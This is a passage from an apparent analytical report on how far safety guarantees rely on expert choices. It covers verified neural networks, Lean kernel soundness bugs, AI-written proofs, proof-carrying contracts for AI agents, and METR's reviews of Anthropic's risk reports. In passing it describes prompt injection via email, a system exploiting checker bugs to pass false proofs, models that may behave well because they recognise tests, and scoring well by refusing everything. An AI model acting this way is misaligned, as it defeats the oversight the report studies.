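Formal verification was far better than random simulation at finding the rare failures, once researchers had chosen the right property to check. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, the same number that other researchers had used to evaluate the original networks. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch averaged about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so at least 93% of the batches contained none. Researchers could verify the right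 property here because a near collision has a simple geometric definition and the motion of an aircraft is well understood.

### Robustness within a radius

Nobody can write a formula for "contains a pedestrian", so researchers who verify image-recognition networks often prove a substitute property called *local robustness*. They choose an input x that the network handles correctly and a radius ε, then check whether the network gives the same answer for every input whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. They reason that a change too small to matter to a person should not change the network's answer.

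Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to five arbitrary inputs would alter the advice from one of the aircraft networks. For one input, the advice stayed the same throughout a radius of 0.025 but not throughout 0.05, while for three others it stayed the same even throughout 0.1. They wrote that people would have to set an acceptable radius for each input individually, and gave no rule for doing so. Each input includes distances, angles and speeds, so a single radius also has no meaning until someone decides how to scale them.

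Image researchers have mostly settled on a few standard values for the radius, the largest change allowed to any pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) used 0.3 for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and 8/255 for small colour photographs. Later researchers kept these values to make their results comparable with earlier ones, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, adopted 8/255 for the same photographs. Standard values are sensible for a competition, but an engineer cannot use them to estimate how much the images from a particular camera will vary.

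The standard radii exclude many harmless-looking changes. A camera movement that shifts a picture by one pixel can change a pixel at the edge of a black shape on a white background from 0 to 1. This change is about 32 times the permitted 8/255, although a person would hardly see a difference. Fog, a sticker on a road sign and an object the network has never seen also usually fall outside the radius.

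A larger radius is not always safer. If it is large enough to include inputs where the correct answer changes, a robust network must be wrong on some of them. A network that labels every picture a cat is robust at every radius. Proofs of robustness are useful against an attacker who can make only tiny changes to an image, which is the problem the definition describes, but they are weak evidence that a car will notice pedestrians.

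### Bugs in what the proof relied on

Even when the property is the right one, something else in the proof's trusted base can fail. Two studies looked for such failures.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three distributed systems whose designers had proved them correct. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users. The bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code. For example, a proof can assume that a file will contain exactly what the program wrote to it, which may be false after a crash.

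The same study also offers evidence in favour of verification. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although such rules are notoriously easy to get wrong. The proofs also narrowed the search for bugs, because they left only a short list of places to check. The researchers built a testing tool that concentrates on those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

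Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee that a neural network is robust. Computers round most numbers slightly, but many verifiers don't account for this, or round differently from the network they are checking. Jia and Rinard searched for images that a verifier only just certified as robust, and found altered versions within the certified radius that the network misclassified.

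Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their solver's rounding meant it could not guarantee correct results. They suggested repeating the calculations with exact arithmetic or producing proofs that a separate program could check. Jia and Rinard recommended that verifiers allow for the largest possible rounding error. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by running the network itself instead of reasoning about its arithmetic.

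Rounding errors affect only inputs at the edge of what the verifier accepts, so they matter most when an attacker is searching for them. They are easier to fix than a badly chosen property. The aircraft collisions that Bak and Tran found did not depend on rounding errors or solver bugs.

### When AI writes the proofs

For decades, the effort of writing proofs limited what people could verify. AI has largely removed that limit in mathematics, so mathematics is a good test of ARIA's expectation that specifications will become the main thing people have to trust.

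In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. The post explains what a reader should check before relying on an AI-generated Lean proof, beginning with whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper and whether the code runs.

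Running the code can be difficult. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and he or she declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

The kernel is part of the trusted base, and it has had bugs too. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found one with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could have used it to get any false theorem accepted, but only where it already had easier ways to cheat. A more serious bug came to light days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The developers published a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to their account quoted in Tildes'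 *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this bug but had a different one. Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both, according to the notes for the next release from Lean (2026). Developers have fixed nanoda's bug as well. A second checker still helps, because an accidental error is unlikely to get past both, but it offers less protection against a capable system that is trying to get a false proof accepted.

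Users can also enlarge the trusted base without meaning to. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short bogus proof that used a Lean command to run compiled code as part of the argument. Anyone who accepts such a proof trusts the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, and here the list included the extra assumption. The developers merged a fix for the more dangerous part of the problem about three hours after receiving the report.

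### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

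An expert would spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. Understanding the statement alone requires checking about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

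This argument works because few mistakes in the definitions would leave the theorem true. If a definition on the list described the wrong group, the right one would be missing, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof of it. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would be detected in the same way.

Safety specifications are usually too weak rather than too strict. If an engineer forgets to include a kind of harm, the specification requires less and becomes easier to prove. For example, the networks satisfied several of the aircraft properties while still allowing collisions. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that a specification is not too strict, but no evidence that it is strict enough.

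There are some measurements of how often formal statements cover less than people assume, though they measure different things. According to the Xena post, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem for about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that have such code. For instance, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary of that conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, so the 13% is how often a reader who assumed so would be wrong, not an error rate.

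The website Artificial Wasteland asked similar questions about its own 26 Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six versions of the kernel accepted every file, but that 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them. In a January 2026 discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, one user concluded that a mostly AI-generated statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was wrong. Someone else had already based a claimed solution on that statement.

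Safety proofs also need world models, which AI can write too. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns rules in plain English into a simulator, which the researchers accept if it runs and never breaks certain declared conditions. In their main tests, the accepted simulators were exact in all 24 runs of 20 steps. But when a much weaker language model wrote the simulators, every one passed the check and none followed the rules correctly in every case. The researchers state that "verified" refers to the declared conditions and not to the rules.

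These figures don't measure how often the best current models make errors when writing safety specifications, and that rate may be considerably lower. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI's role in mathematics but think that a careless rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Mathematicians can at least compare a formal statement with the one they intended, whereas people who want an AI system to be safe often have not yet agreed on what that means.

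### Keeping a contract and being safe

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies machine-checked proof to AI agents that spend money and handle documents for people. The paper is unusually explicit about what the proof does not cover.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent works inside a closed environment called the Airlock. Before each action, such as booking a room, the agent must supply a proof that the action will keep to the contract whatever happens next within the agreed model. The Airlock only checks these proofs.

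Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions then hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious or has followed instructions hidden in an email. The theorem has four assumptions:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the models of the agent's tools include everything the tools can do;
- the Airlock's automatic steps, such as starting the contract and giving refunds, also respect the contract;
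- the software runs as described, and the agent has no other way to act.

None of these checks concerns the agent's intentions or intelligence, so, as in guaranteed safe AI, nobody has to understand the neural network inside it. The checks stay the same if someone replaces the agent with a more capable one, although the isolation has to withstand the new agent.

But the theorem is about the Airlock's records. To get from the records to the world, Ciliberto and colleagues add two more assumptions, citing Smith's argument that a proof relates a system to a model and never the model to the world. *Fidelity* means that the records continue to describe the world correctly. *Adequacy* means that whenever they do, and the contract's conditions hold, the world is safe. If s is the record, w is the world and C is the contract, adequacy is:

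(s correctly describes w) and C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Suppose the agent books rooms for 1,900 euros, and a hotel later charges a 150-euro fee that the payment service should have refused. The record still shows 1,900 euros and every proof is still valid, but the family has paid 2,050. Fidelity has failed, and the evidence that it would hold had to come from the payment service, not the agent's proofs.

A contract can be inadequate even if every record is accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still leave a family with a useless trip. If someone has defined "safe" formally, it may be possible to prove that the contract is adequate, and in simple cases such as a budget the proof is just arithmetic. The family must still decide whether the definition covers what they care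 about. A more capable agent is more likely to find cases that the clauses don't exclude.

The hotel rating shows how a contract that looks entirely formal can still depend on expert judgement. No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the two sides choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's rating as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues call this procedure an "expert". The proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is pleasant, and a hotel could write its description to impress the model.

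Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI assistants that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and, before anyone signs, search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that nobody would want. A family shown a flight to Rome paired with a hotel in Madrid would immediately know which clause was missing. The search is meant to find specifications that require too little, an error that a successful proof cannot reveal. They have not tested how well this works. They suggest that an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, and should count rejected actions as well as violations, so that a system cannot score well by refusing to do anything.

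## Frontier AI evaluations and the judgements behind their thresholds

A contract for booking a trip needs only a few clauses, but nobody has managed to write one that covers everything a general-purpose AI model might do. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, do not claim to have proved them safe. They make weaker claims, usually in words instead of numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's Claude models would act against their developers' intentions in a way that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

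No theorem supports that conclusion, so it is not a guarantee in the sense used so far. But companies use such conclusions for similar purposes, such as deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it. These conclusions rest partly on measurements of the model and partly on the judgement of the people who chose and interpreted those measurements.

### From a threat to a decision

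Developers typically reach a conclusion about risk in five steps, and people make a choice at each one:

1. They pick a threat scenario, such as criminals using AI to break into company networks.
2. They set a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to become realistic.
3. They choose tests for that capability.
4. They set a pass mark, the result at which they will treat the model as having the capability.
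5. They decide what to do, for example release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

Meta has published the first two steps for cyberattacks (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). In one of its scenarios, attackers use AI to take over a fully updated corporate network from start to finish, either quickly or for much less than criminals normally charge. Meta says this would require a model that can reliably complete complex "capture the flag" challenges at a professional's level. These challenges involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

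Someone must still decide what "reliably" means. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt. It will solve about 30% of the challenges if testers allow one attempt at each, and about 97% if they allow ten independent attempts. If the threshold is 50%, the model is below it with one attempt and far above it with ten. The right number of attempts depends on the threat, because an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed has many attempts, while one whose first mistake sets off an alarm has only one.

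The developer usually makes all of these choices. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a report arguing that a model was far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision, after hearing from experts inside and outside the company.

### How three companies word the same threshold

Jackson and colleagues compared companies' cyber thresholds in January 2026. Three leading developers had worded theirs as follows:

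| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal |
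| Anthropic (wording since replaced) | One level only | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Critical | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

A model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary business software by itself but lose track of its plan in a long attack. It would probably reach OpenAI's High level, because criminals can use such flaws. Whether it reached Anthropic's threshold depended on what counts as "significantly". To apply Google DeepMind's wording, someone would also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model and how quickly companies would repair their software, both of which could change even if the model stayed the same.

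Magic, a smaller developer, put numbers in its threshold. One criterion is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new flaws. People can dispute the figure, but its meaning is clear. A model meets another criterion if a malicious person with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Despite the exact figures, the result depends on what counts as "a substantial chance", which is not defined.

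Jackson and colleagues found that companies' thresholds are usually not based on specific threat models and are only weakly connected to evidence. They propose Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked probabilities that people can estimate separately and update. For example, if AI let criminals send ten times as many fraudulent emails and doubled the share of recipients who fall for one, the number of victims would rise twentyfold with current email filters. It would only double if better filters let through a tenth as many emails as current ones would. Experts would still have to supply many of the probabilities, but others could see how much the risk estimate depends on each.

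### What the companies have committed themselves to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

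Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues think a company should state the probability and severity of harm it accepts. It should then pair each level of capability with a required strength of safeguards, and explain why the safeguards keep the risk within the stated limit. Instead, companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot tell what that limit is.

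Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks, so the problem of incomplete lists of harms arises here too. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors', so each could still consider its own risk acceptable if the whole industry became more reckless.

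These scores also depend on the researchers, who chose the criteria and their weights and acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They assessed whether a written commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording matters legally because a regulator would find it hard to show that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

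Companies can also change their thresholds. By the time of the January comparison, OpenAI's framework was in its second version and Google DeepMind's in its third. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions across the industry had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change weakens a commitment or sensibly adapts it without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026.

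One of those revisions shows how much a definition can matter. In February, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change a minor clarification.

The two meanings set very different requirements. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the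 square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find, but stresses that it is very uncertain. On this estimate, a company whose researchers had become three times as productive would be well short of the threshold if it means doubling the overall pace, but well past it under the other meaning.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

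In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. AI that could do research by itself might greatly speed up dangerous work in AI, biology or other fields. Anthropic focused on AI research because it understood that field best and expected it to give early warning about the others. Its main argument that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research was that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

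Opus 4.6 had *saturated* most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, scoring so well that the results could no longer rule out more dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, obtained the survey questions and described them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

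The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. At first, eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers.

Anthropic then contacted those five again. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. METR expected Anthropic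 to correct the report, so it dropped this criticism from its updated review.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five respondents, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure could still bias the result, because Anthropic checked only the answers that implied higher risk. Someone who misread the question and chose the lowest answer would not have received a message.

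The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", a stricter set of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and staff read in the opening sentence that their answers were a main input on whether the model needed those safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

### Why "under 50%" cannot support "very low"

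All 16 people would have chosen the lowest answer whether they thought the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher was 40% or one in a thousand. The survey could not distinguish between these cases, although only the second would justify calling the chance very low.

Agreement among the 16 does not solve this, because they work at the same company and were judging the same model, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if their errors were independent, since 16 independent tests that each missed a fault half the time would almost never all miss it. The sample is also small, even as a measure of staff opinion. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of the staff could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

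Under the bound from the first section, the total risk is at most the risk if the model lacks the ability, plus the probability that the model has it. Even if the staff judged the model well, the survey limits that probability only to 50%, so Anthropic could not have obtained a bound near 1% from this question, whatever its staff believed.

The true risk may have been far below the bound, but Anthropic argued only that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. To show that the risk was that low, it would have needed evidence about what happens once a model can do so.

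METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a record of how long each person had used the model. A finer scale would help only if people could judge such small probabilities, which METR doubted because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

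### A conclusion that was probably right

In May 2026, METR reported that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR based its agreement largely on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had credibly reported that it had done so during months of public use. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

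The outside evidence was good, but much of it came too late to inform the release. People could observe months of harmless public use only because Anthropic had already released the model. If the survey had been wrong, they might have observed harm instead.

METR also identified two missing steps in the argument. First, Anthropic had not shown that automated AI research would give early warning about fields such as biology, although METR thought it probably would. Second, ruling out full automation did not rule out a dramatic acceleration in progress. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster without any model fully replacing a researcher.

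The review was not fully independent. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but did not use it and removed nothing. METR had worked with Anthropic on similar terms before, and METR (2026) had already reviewed a separate report on the risk that the same model would sabotage its developers' work.

### Eight claims about misalignment

In its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", but acknowledged that the evidence could also have supported the old rating. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in one of its filters that it had not noticed for eleven months. The earlier rating had depended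 partly on that filter.

Anthropic built its misalignment argument from eight main claims, most of which it grades in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", the kind of claim that critics of guarantees consider hardest to check. Another is that severe, unknown misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, two with the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two with the weaker conclusion that it is "somewhat unlikely".

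Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all depend on the same thing. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 1, and one argument reduces them to 1 to 4, a chance of 20%. A second, independent argument of equal strength reduces them to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%. If the second argument only restates the first, the chance stays at 20%. If a model behaved well because it recognised the tests, several of these arguments could be wrong at once. Anthropic says one limitation of the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

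In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed with the rating but not with the case for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to suspect that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

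Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it does not measure the risk independently. It does identify what the low rating depends on. If models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating becomes out of date as they grow more capable.

### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

By then, Anthropic's policy gave two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI, and with what it would expect without such help now. Automation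 must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations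 leaned towards thinking that they had not.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took 11 weeks, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. It also mattered which of Anthropic's own models were considered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could have suggested a single jump instead of a faster trend, but that the internal models made this reading untenable.

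Outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the removed evidence. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

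On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

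This was close to the possibility METR had found missing from the Opus 4.6 argument. Anthropic had met a threshold for dangerous acceleration, even though it said its newest released model did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

### The developers' case for judgement

Anthropic had warned in October that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. This is a good reason to let expectations count, but doing so makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish.

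Developers can also fairly say that better tests are not always available, and METR has the same difficulty. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure. A company that accepted only test scores would have to rely on tests that had become too easy for its models. People who work with a model every day can notice failures that no test covers. Anthropic gave METR examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes along with other internal data, and METR counted this as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. Anthropic's survey was flawed because its question was too coarse to support the conclusion, not because it relied on staff. Anthropic had warned that it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

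Judgement is easier to defend when it leads to more caution. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, or if the company had put the stricter safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. If staff could not show that a model was far enough from the threshold, they had to add the safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

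A simple comparison of losses supports this rule. Suppose that adding safeguards means a loss of one unit, and that releasing a dangerous model without them means a loss of 1,000 units on average. If the safeguards prevent that larger loss, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in a thousand. An estimate of "somewhere below 50%" is then enough to justify adding them, but not nearly enough to justify leaving them out. Under these assumptions, the Opus 4.6 survey would have been an argument for stricter safeguards. Experts would still have to estimate both losses.

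For later thresholds, suitable safeguards may not exist or may be beyond what one company can provide. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated its own plans from stronger recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the move away from hard commitments and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow. But in its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments,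 and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

For the research threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. These measures are substantial, but the policy contains no calculation showing that they would keep the risk below a stated level. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

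## Ways to show how much a guarantee depends on expert choices

METR could find the flaw in Anthropic's 16-person survey because it had obtained the questions. Similarly, readers of a safety theorem can judge the expert choices behind it only if the researchers wrote them down. The survey of 104 papers by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers do this.

### What researchers write down now

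The papers appeared between 2014 and 2024; 43 concern verification, 36 concern control, and 25 concern ways of checking and protecting systems while they run. Li and colleagues extracted from each paper the guarantees, the assumptions that supported them, and any remarks about what would happen if an assumption failed. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, or about three guarantees and four assumptions per paper. They then labelled each assumption by subject. An assumption can have several labels, so the shares below are percentages of the 637 labels.

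| Subject | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations match the machine throughout its working range |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other vehicles move no faster than a stated speed |
| Physical conditions | 18.7% | The system starts within a stated region |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor errors stay below a stated size |

Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees, even though a machine can easily cause an accident by missing an obstacle. Papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks, such as a limit on how sharply a network's outputs can change. Most papers treated a network as just another mathematical function.

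Li and colleagues make four recommendations to researchers:

- Say whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the shape and size of the starting region and test how the result changes with its size.
- State the conditions on sensors and perception, such as the most noise and delay they may have, and test tighter and looser versions.
- Report figures that describe any neural network, such as its calibration error and the conditions it is meant for.
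- Describe uncertainty in a standard form that separates chance in collecting the data from chance in operation.

The standard form in the last recommendation is:

P_data[ P_run(safe) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose α is 1% and δ is 5%. If engineers repeatedly collected new data and built a system each time, at least 95% of those systems would be safe in at least 99% of runs. The rest could be much less safe, which a claim of "99% safe" alone would not show.

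The survey has limits. People assigned the labels by hand, and two people checked only 10–20% of the sample. The broadest label, for the choice of mathematical abstraction, may have been applied to assumptions about sensors or networks. The sample also excluded research on security and on interaction with people, and page limits may explain some omissions. A low share is not always a fault, since a controller without a camera needs no assumption about perception. Most importantly, counting assumptions does not show which ones matter, because a paper could list twenty harmless assumptions and omit the one that fails.

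### A register of expert inputs

A register lists each expert input in its own row, with its value, who supplied it and on what evidence, how somebody else could check it, and what would happen if it were wrong.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method, in which developers answer 17 questions about their system and give evidence for each answer. Three developers tried it on their own projects. When asked whether the system could detect situations unlike its training, one drone developer described two specific mechanisms. Another wrote "I don't have a complete answer for this" and assumed that the drone would already have some way of detecting anomalies. In a register, the second answer would be a row with no source and no check, so a reviewer would know to start there.

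SafeOpt, the method for tuning machines safely, is a good subject for a full register because researchers have studied its inputs closely. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes how practitioners choose several of these inputs. The table below combines that review with the analysis by Fiedler and colleagues.

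| Input | Where it can come from | How someone could check it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, including its length scale | Convention, or experience with similar machines | Compare its predictions with results from a similar machine or a simulator | The band can be too narrow, so unsafe settings look safe |
| Norm bound, B | Usually nobody supplies one, and engineers set β to 2 or 3 instead | No known method based on realistic knowledge of a machine; estimates from data need further assumptions | Too low: unsafe trials. Too high: the search gets stuck |
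| Noise bound, R | Sensor specifications or repeated measurements | Repeat one safe setting many times, although noise may be larger at other settings | Too low: the band is too narrow |
| Slope bound, L | Physical knowledge, a simulation or a sensitivity analysis | Compare it with known physical limits; trials can show only that it is too low | Too low: unsafe trials. Too high: slow progress |
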